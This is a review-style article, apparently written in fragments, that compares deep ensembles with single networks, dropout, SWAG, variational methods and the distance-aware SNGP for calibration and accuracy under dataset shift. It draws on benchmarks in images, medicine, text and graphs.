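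An ensemble can become less confident on noisy inputs without any information about the noise. If all five members give "cat" a probability of 0.95 on a sharp photograph, their average is 0.95. If noise lowers one member's probability to 0.05, the average drops to 0.77. Ovadia and colleagues explain their results in roughly this way, crediting the methods that account for uncertainty about the model itself. The explanation requires that the noise cause errors in some members but not others.

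Temperature scaling still improved the single network's calibration on corrupted photographs, but worsened it on advertising data. The Criteo dataset contains 37 million examples, each with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, and the task is to predict whether a user clicks an ad. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing categorical values with random ones at increasing rates. The median ECE was 0.097 for the single network and 0.113 after temperature scaling.

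### Where other methods won

The Criteo results also weaken the case for ensembles. The ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, no better than a single network's, and dropout's was 0.085. The ensemble had the best median Brier score, 0.366 against 0.373 for dropout and 0.385 for the single network, but dropout overtook it once random values had replaced more than 60% of the categorical ones.

On MNIST, variational inference was the least accurate method on normal digits, but it had by far the best Brier score when Ovadia and colleagues rotated or displaced the digits far enough. It lost this advantage on harder data. It trailed the ensemble on CIFAR-10, they found it difficult to get working on ImageNet, and its ECE on Criteo was 0.254. They concluded that rankings on MNIST are a poor guide to rankings on other datasets, which matters because many papers on uncertainty have used MNIST.

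Temperature scaling also did best on one test. When the CIFAR-10 networks received images of house numbers, which belong to none of their classes, the temperature-scaled network's predictions had the highest entropy.

In the genomics test, the ensemble did better than the other methods but still performed poorly. The classifiers had learned to identify ten kinds of bacteria from DNA sequences, and the test set also included sequences from 60 other kinds. Of the predictions the ensemble made with at least 90% confidence, fewer than 65% were right. Any prediction for a sequence from the 60 unknown kinds counts as an error, so this figure depends on their share of the test set.

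### Ten networks or one wider one

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether size explains the ensemble's results, since an ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as one network. On CIFAR-10, they doubled the number of filters in the single network and in the dropout network. Under medium and heavy corruption, the wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the originals.

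This control is useful but limited. Doubling the filters in every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights, so the wide network still had less than half as many weights as the ensemble. The control also tested only one increase in size, for one architecture on one small dataset. It doesn't address effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's in-distribution accuracy predicts.

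Most of the benefit comes from the first few members. On CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues still saw improvement as they went up to 50 members, but five were enough for most of it, and under increasing blur the returns diminished beyond five on ImageNet as well. The earlier ImageNet results of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, on unshifted photographs, show how quickly the curve flattens:

| Members | Error rate | Negative log-likelihood |
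|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

On both measures, five members achieve nearly nine tenths of the improvement that ten achieve.

Dropout saves training time and storage compared with an ensemble, but at equal numbers of runs the two methods need about the same computation at prediction time. The benchmark used 128 runs per image for dropout and only ten for the ensemble, although dropout would have lost little with far fewer, since its gains also diminished beyond about five samples.

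### Realistic shifts and pretrained networks

Artificially blurring photographs is a poor substitute for the shift caused by a new camera or hospital, and most practitioners now start from a pretrained network. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) therefore tests pretrained networks and uses six datasets from WILDS, a collection of tasks with shifts that occur in practice. It compares ensembles with more Bayesian methods than the 2019 benchmark did. The paper calls its shifted test sets "out-of-distribution", but the results concern covariate shift.

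For the image classification tasks, each ensemble had five members. All five started from the same weights, pretrained on ImageNet, but each had its own randomly initialised last layer and was then trained on the new task. The standard method instead initialises all of each member's weights randomly.

| Task and shift | Accuracy, single → ensemble | ECE, single → ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs, new cameras | 0.708 → 0.752 | 0.140 → 0.019 |
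| Land use in satellite images, other years | 0.518 → 0.569 | 0.353 → 0.128 |
| The same, worst region of the world | 0.310 → 0.342 | 0.526 → 0.271 |
| Genetic treatments in cell images, new laboratory batches | 0.083 → 0.122 | 0.262 → 0.071 |
| Star ratings of product reviews, new reviewers | 0.655 → 0.659 | 0.067 → 0.058 |
| Toxic comments, worst demographic group | 0.420 → 0.419 | 0.353 → 0.349 |

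On the image tasks, ensembles reduced the calibration error by half or more. In the worst satellite region, the single network was right 31% of the time with an average confidence of 84%, and the ensemble was right 34% of the time with an average confidence of 61%. This is a big improvement, but neither set of probabilities is reliable in that region.

But on the two text tasks, reviews and comments, Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and ensembling made almost no difference. They suspect that members starting from the same pretrained weights all reach much the same solution. This can't be the whole explanation, because the image networks also shared their starting weights and gained a great deal from ensembling, and the researchers attribute the failure mostly to the task and the architecture. DistilBERT was the only language model they tested,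 so it's unclear whether the problem affects others.

Some rival methods did better on text. Last-layer variational inference raised accuracy on the worst group of comments from 42% to 54%, though it remained badly overconfident. Dropout had an ECE of 0.020 on the reviews, about a third of the ensemble's 0.058.

SWAG also appears to beat ensembles in some cases. It saves the weights repeatedly during a single training run, fits a Gaussian to them and averages the predictions of networks sampled from it. On the worst group of comments, its ECE was 0.197, compared with 0.349 for the ensemble. Over all the comments, however, it was underconfident by 15 percentage points, while the ensemble was off by 1. SWAG was less confident everywhere, which helped where the other methods were most overconfident.

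The same thing seems to have happened in SWAG's best result on images. On CIFAR-10 photographs with the strongest corruption, its ECE was 0.018 and the ensemble's 0.075. Seligmann and colleagues also report a signed calibration error, accuracy minus confidence, which is negative for an overconfident model. In percentage points:

| Corruption strength | Single network | SWAG | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
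| None | −4.5 | +4.2 | +0.3 |
| 1 | −8.0 | +4.7 | −0.3 |
| 3 | −12.8 | +3.1 | −2.7 |
| 5 | −21.7 | −1.2 | −7.5 |

All three become more overconfident as the corruption gets stronger. SWAG starts out underconfident, so the strongest corruption happens to bring its confidence close to its accuracy. The ensemble starts with the two close together and ends up overconfident. Someone who expects severe shift most of the time could reasonably choose SWAG, but it would be underconfident on ordinary photographs. At the strongest corruption, the ensemble was more accurate than SWAG, 73% against 70%, and the two had almost the same negative log-likelihood.

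The regression task was to estimate the wealth of an area from satellite images. Seligmann and colleagues measured the gap between how often the models' confidence intervals should have contained the true value and how often they did. The gap averaged 38 percentage points for a single network and 28 for the ensemble, but only 21 for a variational method that adds a compact set of random factors to the weights.

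Ensembles can be combined with these methods by using dropout or SWAG networks as members. For image networks, Seligmann and colleagues found that such combinations improved only slightly on plain ensembles.

### What medical studies call a deep ensemble

Some of the medical literature that appears to support deep ensembles has tested cross-validation ensembles instead. In medical image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a scan, the most popular software trains five networks by cross-validation. It divides the training data into five parts and trains each network on a different four. Researchers often reuse these networks as an ensemble because doing so requires no extra training. In *Lost in the Folds*, Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026) examined 14 studies and found that seven had described a cross-validation ensemble as a deep ensemble.

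They then compared true deep ensembles with cross-validation ensembles on pelvic MRI, abdominal CT and photographs of the retina, using five members each and identical settings. Segmentation accuracy was practically the same. On familiar data, the deep ensembles were better calibrated on all three datasets, with average calibration errors of 0.167, 0.183 and 0.179, against 0.193, 0.196 and 0.199 for the cross-validation ensembles. Disagreement among the deep ensembles' members was also slightly better at identifying badly segmented scans, but these differences were small and not statistically significant. On two of the datasets, however, the cross-validation ensembles' uncertainty matched the disagreements between human annotators more closely.

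Each cross-validation member trains on only 80% of the data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of less data from the effect of different data. The result is still consistent with the original finding that members do better when each trains on the full dataset.

Under shift, the results are less clear. Kirscher and colleagues tested on scans from another site, patients whose cysts distort the outlines of their organs, and retinal photographs from another eye centre. Deep ensembles did better on all three when measured by a calibration score that focuses on organ boundaries. They also did better on the ordinary calibration score, but the difference was statistically clear only for the patients with cysts, and the results for detecting bad segmentations were mixed. One of the shifted sets had only four patients. Kirscher and colleagues conclude that neither kind of ensemble is consistently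 more robust, and they did not compare either kind with a single network.

### Referring uncertain cases to a doctor

A common plan in medicine is to let an ensemble handle the clear cases and send the rest to a doctor. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, tested this plan under dataset shift. They trained five networks on a dataset of 5,000 ultrasound images to tell malignant thyroid nodules from benign ones, recalibrated each network and averaged their probabilities. They then applied the system, unchanged, to 614 images from another dataset.

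The ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.190. The AUROC for telling malignant nodules from benign ones fell from 0.94 to 0.79.

The system referred an image to a radiologist if the ensemble's members disagreed too much, with the threshold set so that 80% of the development images would pass. It also referred images with intermediate probabilities, and for the rest it recommended for or against a biopsy. It referred 31% of the images in the original dataset and 63% in the new one. This increase on unfamiliar data required no adjustment to the system, as supporters of ensembles would hope.

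The recommendations that it still made were much less reliable. The share of nodules recommended for biopsy that were malignant fell from 95% on the original data to 62% (138 of 221) on the new data. Malignant nodules were less common in the new dataset (38% of images, down from 71%), but at the system's original error rates, that would have reduced the figure only to about 83%. The rest of the drop is a loss of performance. A stricter policy, which Sadib and colleagues had chosen in advance for the new dataset, referred 84% of the images, and 77% of its biopsy recommendations were for malignant nodules. Neither policy recommended against biopsy for any malignant nodule, but only six images received that recommendation at all.

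Disagreement between members, measured by mutual information, was also worse than the confidence of the averaged prediction at ranking likely errors on the original dataset, so it was not the best signal for deciding which cases to refer.

Sadib and colleagues compared the ensemble with its individual members only on the original dataset, where the AUROC was 0.938 for the ensemble and 0.935 for the average member, and the difference in ECE was within the noise. Their results show how much an ensemble can deteriorate at a new site, but a single network might have deteriorated more.

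## The case that a better single model would do as well

Most of the evidence for ensembles compares an ensemble with one of its own members or with another single network of about the same size. The ensemble is usually more accurate on familiar data, and models that are more accurate on familiar data tend to be more accurate on shifted data too. Its advantage under shift may therefore come from being a better model, and there are other ways to get one. Abe and colleagues tested this explanation and found no sign that ensembles beat single networks that are equally good on familiar data.

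### Effective robustness

The test requires predicting how well a model should do on shifted data from how well it does on familiar data. To make this prediction, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plot the accuracy of many ordinary models on the shifted test set against their accuracy on the original one. The points tend to lie close to a line. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line.

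Here is an example with invented numbers. Four single networks have accuracies of 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% on the original test set, and 56%, 64%, 72% and 80% on photographs from a new camera. They all lie on the line

shifted accuracy = 1.6 × original accuracy − 72

An ensemble of four copies of the 90% network reaches 92.5% on the original test set, and the line predicts that a network with that accuracy will score 76% on the new camera. If the ensemble scores 76%, it beats its members by 4 points, but its effective robustness is zero, because a single network with 92.5% accuracy on the original test set should do just as well. If it scores 79%, its effective robustness is 3 points, and averaging has helped more than the ensemble's original accuracy explains.

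Taori and colleagues call the improvement over the unmodified model relative robustness, and argue that a useful method needs both kinds of robustness. A network that scored 70% on the original photographs and 50% on the new ones would be 10 points above the line, but still worse than the other four.

### Ensembles on the single-model trend

Abe and colleagues collected 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10, covering 32 architectures, and 78 trained on ImageNet, each with a different architecture. They built ensembles from ten CIFAR-10 architectures and three ImageNet ones, taking five separately trained copies of each architecture and averaging the probabilities of four copies at a time.

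They tested these models on several kinds of shifted data. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are newer test sets collected by the original procedures, but networks still do worse on them than on the original test sets. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its images from ImageNet. The remaining sets contain artificially corrupted photographs.

The ensembles' error rates followed the same trend as those of single models. Much of the earlier evidence for ensembles came from probabilistic scores, so Abe and colleagues repeated the test with negative log-likelihood (NLL), the Brier score and the square root of the squared calibration error, which is the reliability term of the Brier score. The table shows R², the share of the variation in scores on shifted data that is explained by one straight line fitted to single networks and ensembles together.

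| Score | CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | ImageNet to ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.853 | 0.995 |
| NLL | 0.894 | 0.989 |
| Brier score | 0.876 | 0.989 |
| Root squared calibration error | 0.791 | 0.111 |

For the first three scores on ImageNet, the fit is so close that ensembles can barely deviate from the line. The CIFAR-10 column is weaker evidence because 380 of its 434 points are ensembles, so the line mostly describes them. The paper also prints identical figures for CIFAR-10.1, presumably by mistake, so it's unclear which of the two test sets they belong to. In the plots, however, ensembles and single models overlap on both datasets.

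The result for calibration is less secure. On ImageNet, the points form two separate groups, depending on the architecture, and one line through both explains only 11% of the variation. Abe and colleagues can say only that ensembles there were no better calibrated under shift than single models with similar calibration on familiar data.

The test could not be run on expected calibration error (ECE), because a model's ECE on familiar data barely predicted its ECE on shifted data. On CIFAR-10.1, the ensembles showed some advantage in ECE over comparable single networks. Ensembles looked most impressive on ECE in the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, so this part of their reputation still stands. But the Brier score and NLL are better measures, and on those the ensembles had no special advantage.

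The evidence for this case is also weaker under severe corruption, where the 2019 benchmark found the largest benefit from ensembling. Ensembles and single networks still overlapped heavily at the highest corruption levels, but the single networks no longer followed a clear trend there, so the comparison is only rough.

Abe and colleagues also tested more varied ensembles, because four copies of one architecture may be too similar to add robustness. They sorted the single models into bands of similar accuracy and built ensembles from four randomly chosen models in each band, usually with different architectures. These ensembles also fell on the trend. The ImageNet members were all standard models, so the result doesn't cover ensembles that pair a standard model with one built to be robust.

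Implicit ensembles, which imitate an ensemble within one network, also followed the trend. The evidence is thin, since it covers only 18 models, which used either Monte Carlo dropout or MIMO, a method that trains several subnetworks inside one network. Abe and colleagues also list BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, among the methods they tested. But *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) finds that BatchEnsemble behaves more like a single network than a true ensemble, so we would expect it to follow the single-model trend.

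### One wide network against four ordinary ones

Two models can have the same average score and still succeed on different images. To check for this, Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4, a similar design whose layers are four times as wide. The ensemble's accuracy was 94.26% on CIFAR-10 and 86.10% on CIFAR-10.1, while the wide network's was 94.28% and 86.26%.

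An ensemble and a wider network improved on the Brier score of a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. Their per-image improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

Some correlation is inevitable because both improvements are measured from the same ResNet-18 score, so an image that ResNet-18 gets badly wrong leaves room for either method to do better. Comparing matched models of the same kind is more informative, and Abe and colleagues did this as a control. The improvements of the ensemble and the wide network were about as similar as those of two ensembles or two single networks, with no statistically significant difference. They repeated the experiment with an ensemble of VGG-11 networks, an older design, and got the same result on CINIC-10, where the ensemble's accuracy was 67.9% and the wide network's was 68.8%.

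### Why widening and averaging might be equivalent

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove that the two methods are equivalent for a simplified kind of network. A random-feature regressor computes D fixed random functions of its input and learns only how to weight and add them. If D is larger than the number of training examples, many different weightings fit the training data exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest one. As D grows, the prediction for an input x approaches

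h(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where y holds the training targets, K the similarity of each pair of training inputs, and k(x) the similarity of x to each of them.

Dern and colleagues show that the average of infinitely many narrower regressors is exactly the same function, h, as a single infinitely wide regressor, as long as each narrower regressor has more features than there are training examples. The two models therefore make the same predictions under any shift in the test data. For finite models the match is approximate. An ensemble of M regressors and a single regressor M times as wide both vary around h, with roughly 1/M the variance of one narrow regressor.

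The proof needs members large enough to fit the training data exactly, because averaging smaller ones has a smoothing effect that changes the result. The theorem also assumes regression with little or no penalty on large weights, whereas real classifiers learn their own features and an ensemble averages their probabilities. In experiments with small neural networks on housing data, Dern and colleagues found that ensembles and single large networks had nearly the same error, which suggests that the result carries over at least to simple cases.

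*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) reports that networks of different widths make nearly the same predictions on simple image data, but that on harder tasks, ImageNet and language modelling, one wide network does better than an ensemble of narrower ones. Averaging removes the random differences between the narrow networks but leaves the errors they all make because they are narrow.

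Kirsch (2024) suggests in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that the similarity may also arise because a large network already works as an ensemble internally. He supports this by splitting large models into sub-models that disagree with one another. It is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why widening a network and averaging several networks help on the same images.

### Finding a single model that matches

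None of this makes ensembling useless. Averaging is guaranteed to help relative to the average member, on any data. For the Brier score, added up over the classes, the improvement on each input is exactly the variance of the members' predictions:

average Brier score of the members − Brier score of the ensemble = Var

If two members give "cat" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and the animal is a cat, their Brier scores are 0.005 and 1.805, which average 0.905. The ensemble predicts 0.50 and scores 0.5, an improvement of 0.405. The improvement would be the same if the animal were a dog.

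Experiments have found that ensembling still helps under dataset shift. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that ensembles of three randomly chosen classifiers had lower ECE and Brier scores on shifted data than their members, with every recalibration method tested. Abe and colleagues don't dispute such results, because their claim is about single models that match the whole ensemble.

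Abe and colleagues concede that training a single network as good as an ensemble is not always straightforward. When Ovadia and colleagues doubled the width of their network, it became no more accurate under medium or heavy corruption. Their experiment doesn't contradict Abe and colleagues, because it never produced a single network as good as the ensemble.

*Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model…* (Seelaboyina and Khan, 2026) compared one network pretrained on chest X-rays with an ensemble of five architectures pretrained on ordinary photographs. The single network had an average AUROC of 0.828 over 14 findings, and the ensemble had 0.814. Combining all six networks gave 0.822, less than the single network alone. The single network's advantage depended on its training procedure. When it was trained with the ensemble's procedure instead of its own, its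 AUROC was only 0.798, below the ensemble's. The study shows that a single model can outperform an ensemble and that an unsuitable training procedure can hide this. It doesn't show how either would do under shift, because all the test images came from the same source as the training data.

*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasting, reports that no single training run matched an ensemble of 100 networks, and that the ensemble's advantage grew under shift. However, it compared the ensemble with single networks of the same architecture. Abe and colleagues would expect the ensemble to win that comparison, and would instead compare it with a larger or better single network.

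### A possible exception in sleep recordings

*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) provides the best candidate for a counterexample. Its networks classify brain recordings from mice as waking or one of two sleep stages. The shifted data come from mice with narcolepsy and from animals in other laboratories, including rats. One method tested was stochastic weight averaging (SWA), a simpler relative of SWAG that averages the saved weights into a single network. The table gives Brier scores, multiplied by 100, for two architectures, first on familiar and then on shifted data.

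| Model | U-Sleep | CNN-GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single network | 9.4 → 24.2 | 8.1 → 21.5 |
| Single SWA network | 7.1 → 21.7 | 6.9 → 21.2 |
| Ensemble of ten ordinary networks | 7.0 → 16.2 | 7.3 → 18.7 |
| Ensemble of ten SWA networks | 6.7 → 16.6 | 6.8 → 20.9 |

With the U-Sleep architecture, the SWA network is almost as good as the ordinary ensemble on familiar data but much worse on shifted data. An ensemble with effective robustness would produce this pattern. But the shifted scores have considerable uncertainty. Their 95% intervals, 21.7 ± 4.8 and 16.2 ± 1.3, overlap slightly, and Sørensen and colleagues warn that the ensemble's interval is probably too narrow.

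The CNN-GRU results suggest a different explanation, that SWA itself improves performance on familiar data more than on shifted data. The SWA network again does better than the ordinary ensemble on familiar data but worse under shift, and the ensemble of ten SWA networks has nearly the same problem. Another method also trains only one solution, but makes it tolerate random changes to its weights. It matched the ordinary ensemble almost exactly, with 7.4 on familiar data and 18.8 on shifted data.

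Sørensen and colleagues didn't fit a trend through many single networks, so their results don't show whether the U-Sleep ensemble lies above the usual line or the SWA network lies below it. The question is worth settling because the gap is large and the shifts occur naturally in a medical task.

### Pretrained models follow other trends

The line in an effective robustness test depends on which models it is fitted to. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) fits the line to networks trained from scratch and checks where fine-tuned pretrained networks fall. On ImageNetV2, the pretrained networks all lie close to the line, as the ensembles of Abe and colleagues did. On ImageNet Sketch, which consists of drawings, some lie well above it. A single network with suitable pretraining can therefore have effective robustness on some shifts, which strengthens the case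 for looking for a better model before building an ensemble.

Pretraining also complicates comparisons between ensembles and single models. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) notes that vision models with different pretraining can follow different accuracy trends. If someone compared an ensemble of pretrained networks with single networks trained from scratch, the benefit of pretraining could look like a benefit of ensembling. Among language models, however, the study found that several families, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, shared one accuracy trend after fine-tuning. In the text experiments by Seligmann and colleagues, ensembling hardly helped, so a single model would need very little improvement to match an ensemble.

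### Graph networks, where there is little to match

Graph neural networks are another case where ensembling adds little. They make predictions about the nodes of a network, such as points on a road map, by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring nodes. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, compared ensembles of five graph networks with single ones, using the factor by which the ensemble raises the likelihood of the correct answers:

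exp(NLL of the single network − NLL of the ensemble)

Ensembles raise the likelihood by about 20% on classic image benchmarks. In the graph experiments, they raised it by less than 1% for classification and typically by about 5% for regression.

To create a structural shift, Vieira and colleagues ranked the nodes of two large graphs by how densely their neighbours are connected to each other. They trained on the nodes with the most loosely connected neighbours and tested on those with the most densely connected. Performance dropped sharply, and on the regression dataset the share of variance that the ensemble explained fell from 0.60 to 0.36. But the ensemble's advantage over a single network did not grow. The ensemble raised the likelihood by less than 3% on the regression dataset, slightly less than without the shift, and by less than 1% on the classification dataset.

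Even these small gains came mostly from better point predictions. On two of the three main regression datasets without shift, Vieira and colleagues kept the ensemble's average prediction but replaced its variance with that of one randomly chosen member, and NLL improved almost as much as with the full ensemble. The best individual training runs sometimes matched the ensemble, so the researchers suggest training several networks and keeping the one that does best on validation data.

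The reason is that the members barely disagree. Averaging their weights into one network generally gave worse results than a single member, which indicates that the weights differ, but the members compute nearly the same function. Vieira and colleagues attribute this similarity to smoothing. Combining information from neighbours tends to make neighbouring predictions similar, and the training labels fix the predictions at the labelled nodes, so predictions at the other nodes have little room to vary.

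They prove a bound that makes this precise. Define the energy of a set of predictions as the sum, over all connected pairs of nodes, of the squared difference between their predictions. If the members fit the training labels exactly and their average energy is at most ρ, then

total variance between members ≤ (ρ − E) / λ

where E is the lowest energy that any fit to the labels can have, and λ is larger when the graph connects the unlabelled nodes well to the labelled ones. For example, take three nodes in a row and label the outer two 0 and 2. The smoothest fit predicts 1 in the middle, with an energy of 2, and λ is also 2. If the members' average energy is 2.5, the variance of their predictions for the middle node can be at most 0.25.

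The bound explains the agreement only if trained networks keep their energy low, which Vieira and colleagues consider likely but can't guarantee. The largest gain from ensembling, roughly 14%, fits this explanation well because it was on a dataset where connected nodes often differ, so a good model can't be very smooth. The argument relies on how graph networks combine neighbours, and doesn't carry over to image classifiers, where ensembles help much more.

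Vieira and colleagues also tested the models on filling in missing traffic speeds on a road network. The ensemble's NLL was 2.39, only slightly better than the single network's 2.51, and both were much worse than the 1.37 from predicting the same bell curve everywhere. The best NLL, 0.98, came from a single Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty increases with distance from the labelled nodes. Its speed estimates were also more accurate, with a typical error of 11.1 against the ensemble's 13.6.

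## The case for single networks that measure distance from the training data

The Gaussian process that did best on the traffic data is distance-aware: its uncertainty grows as an input moves away from the training examples. Ordinary networks generally lack this property, and averaging several of them does not add it. A distance-aware classifier could give high uncertainty for the fox that every member of an ensemble classifies as a cat, and it would need only one network.

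### The worst-case argument

In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) use a worst-case (minimax) criterion to argue that a network should measure distance from the training data. A model has to give probabilities for every possible input, but its training data cover only some of them. It can learn from the data how likely each label is for familiar inputs, but the labels for unfamiliar inputs could follow any pattern. Liu and colleagues look for the probabilities with the best expected score under the most damaging pattern.

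For an unfamiliar input, the answer is to give every class the same probability. Take the Brier score, added up over K classes. Equal probabilities score 1 − 1/K whatever the true label is. Any other prediction gives some class j a probability below 1/K, and if j is the true label, the score is

1 − 2pⱼ + Σₖ pₖ²

This is always worse than 1 − 1/K, because pⱼ is below 1/K and the sum of squares is at least 1/K. With two classes, a model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 scores 1.805 if the animal is a dog, while a 50/50 prediction scores 0.5 whichever animal it is. The result also holds for negative log-likelihood (NLL) and a wider family of proper scores.

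Over all inputs, the best strategy is a mixture:

p(y | x) = P(familiar) × p_model(y | x) + P(unfamiliar) × 1/K

Liu and colleagues argue that a model must estimate how likely an input is to be familiar, and therefore needs to know how far the input lies from the training data. They call this distance awareness a necessary condition for high-quality uncertainty estimates.

The mathematics is sound, but it shows that equal probabilities are best only if the labels of unfamiliar inputs can be as damaging as possible. Liu, Padhy and colleagues acknowledge this in their longer follow-up, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022). If a classifier with a class for trucks is shown a pickup truck, for example, leaning towards "truck" is sensible. Most covariate shift is like this. In their experiments, an ordinary network still classified 55% of corrupted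 CIFAR-100 photographs correctly, and giving each of the 100 classes a probability of 1% would discard that information.

The argument also depends on scoring each prediction against a true label that is one of the K classes, and a wolf has no such label. The network should still have low confidence on the wolf, but for the simpler reason that every class it can predict is incorrect.

The step from familiarity to distance is informal too. A model could estimate familiarity in some other way, and the theory leaves the choice of distance open. The 2020 paper uses the average squared distance from an input to the training examples, which can give odd results. If half the training examples lie at −10 on a line and half at 10, this average is 200 for an input at 10 but only 100 for an input at 0, so the empty middle counts as closer to the training data than the training examples do. The method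 Liu and colleagues built does not have this flaw, because its uncertainty depends on whether any training examples are nearby.

### Why a softmax layer measures the wrong distance

The last hidden layer of a network turns an input x into a list of numbers, its features h(x). An ordinary output layer computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of these features. The difference between two classes' logits is zero on a flat boundary between them and grows in size with distance from it. Confidence therefore depends on the distance from the boundary, whether or not any training examples are nearby.

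Suppose a classifier's output layer takes a single feature h, the training dogs lie around h = −2, the training cats lie around h = 2, and the logit for "cat" exceeds the logit for "dog" by 1.5h. A typical cat gets a confidence of 0.95. An input at h = 10, far from every training example, gets 0.9999997. Averaging five such layers changes little if all five put their boundary between the two groups, because each is extremely confident at h = 10.

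Liu and colleagues showed this on two-dimensional toy data with two moon-shaped classes and a third cluster of points left out of training. Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of ten networks were both uncertain near the boundary between the moons but confident about the third cluster. A Gaussian process working directly on the coordinates was uncertain about the third cluster.

### Feature collapse

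A better output layer cannot help detect an unusual input if the hidden layers have already discarded what makes it unusual. This can happen because a classifier only needs to keep the information that separates its classes. If snout length is enough to tell the training cats from the training dogs, the network may discard most other details and give a fox with a dog-like snout nearly the same features as a dog. This mapping of different inputs to the same features is called feature collapse.

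When Liu and colleagues replaced only the output layer with a Gaussian process in the toy experiment, the network's uncertainty still mostly followed the boundary between the moons.

### How SNGP works

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) therefore changes both the hidden layers and the output layer.

The hidden layers must be residual blocks, which output their input x plus a correction g(x). If g multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most α, where α < 1, the block multiplies that distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α, so two different inputs can't produce the same output.

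Spectral normalisation enforces such a limit during training. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. After each training step, SNGP estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a chosen limit c, scales the matrix down so that its norm equals c.

The guarantee is weak for deep networks because the factors multiply across blocks. With twelve blocks and α = 0.5, distances could shrink to 1/4096 of their original size or grow 130-fold. Under a much stricter limit, each block would pass its input on almost unchanged and so do nothing useful. Liu and colleagues treat c as a setting to tune and aim only for approximate preservation of distances.

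The output layer is an approximate Gaussian process, which treats two inputs as related to the extent that their features are close. An exact version would need computation proportional to the cube of the number of training examples, so SNGP uses D random cosine waves instead, with D = 1,024:

φ(x) = √(2/D) cos(−W h(x) + b)

The random numbers in W and b stay fixed during training. The product φ(x)·φ(x′) is close to 1 when two inputs have nearly identical features and close to 0 when their features are very different. The logit is φ(x)·β, and ordinary gradient descent trains β together with the hidden layers.

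In the last pass through the training data, SNGP also adds up a matrix that records which directions of φ the data cover. For two classes, its inverse C, the covariance of β, satisfies

C⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

where pᵢ is the predicted probability for training example i. The variance of the logit for a new input is then

v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ C φ(x)

If 100 training examples have the same φ as the new input, and the model predicts each with a probability of 0.95, each adds 0.0475 to the denominator and the variance is 1/(1 + 4.75) = 0.17. If no training example resembles the input, the variance is about 1, its maximum.

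Finally, the variance lowers the confidence:

p = softmax( logits / √(1 + (π/8) v(x)) )

The square root acts like the temperature T in temperature scaling, except that it increases with distance from the training data instead of being the same for every input.

A variance of 1 alone reduces a confidence of 0.95 only to 0.92. The 2022 version of SNGP also multiplies the variance by an amplitude fitted on held-out data. If this raised the variance to 20, the confidence would fall from 0.95 to 0.73. The logits, φ(x)·β, also shrink towards zero for an input unlike all the training examples, because β is a combination of those examples' φ vectors. Far enough from the training data, both effects push the prediction towards equal probabilities.

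A single network that measures distance from the training data runs only once per prediction. In the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, SNGP took 6.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.9 for an ordinary network and 38.1 for an ensemble of ten.

### SNGP against ensembles

The most complete comparison is in the 2022 paper, in which Liu and colleagues used a wide residual network on the two CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. On clean photographs, SNGP was about as accurate as an ordinary network on all three datasets. The ensemble was more accurate than either, by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and about 2 points on the other two. The table shows results on corrupted photographs, including expected calibration error (ECE).

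| Corrupted test set and score | Single network | SNGP | Ensemble of ten | SNGP ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 79.0% | 79.3% | 80.4% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 0.153 | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.042 |
| CIFAR-10, NLL | 1.042 | 0.745 | 0.768 | 0.590 |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 55.0% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ECE | 0.258 | 0.060 | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| CIFAR-100, NLL | 2.663 | 1.919 | 2.078 | 1.752 |
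| ImageNet, accuracy | 40.5% | 41.1% | 44.9% | 44.9% |
| ImageNet, ECE | 0.103 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| ImageNet, NLL | 3.21 | 3.03 | 2.82 | 2.77 |

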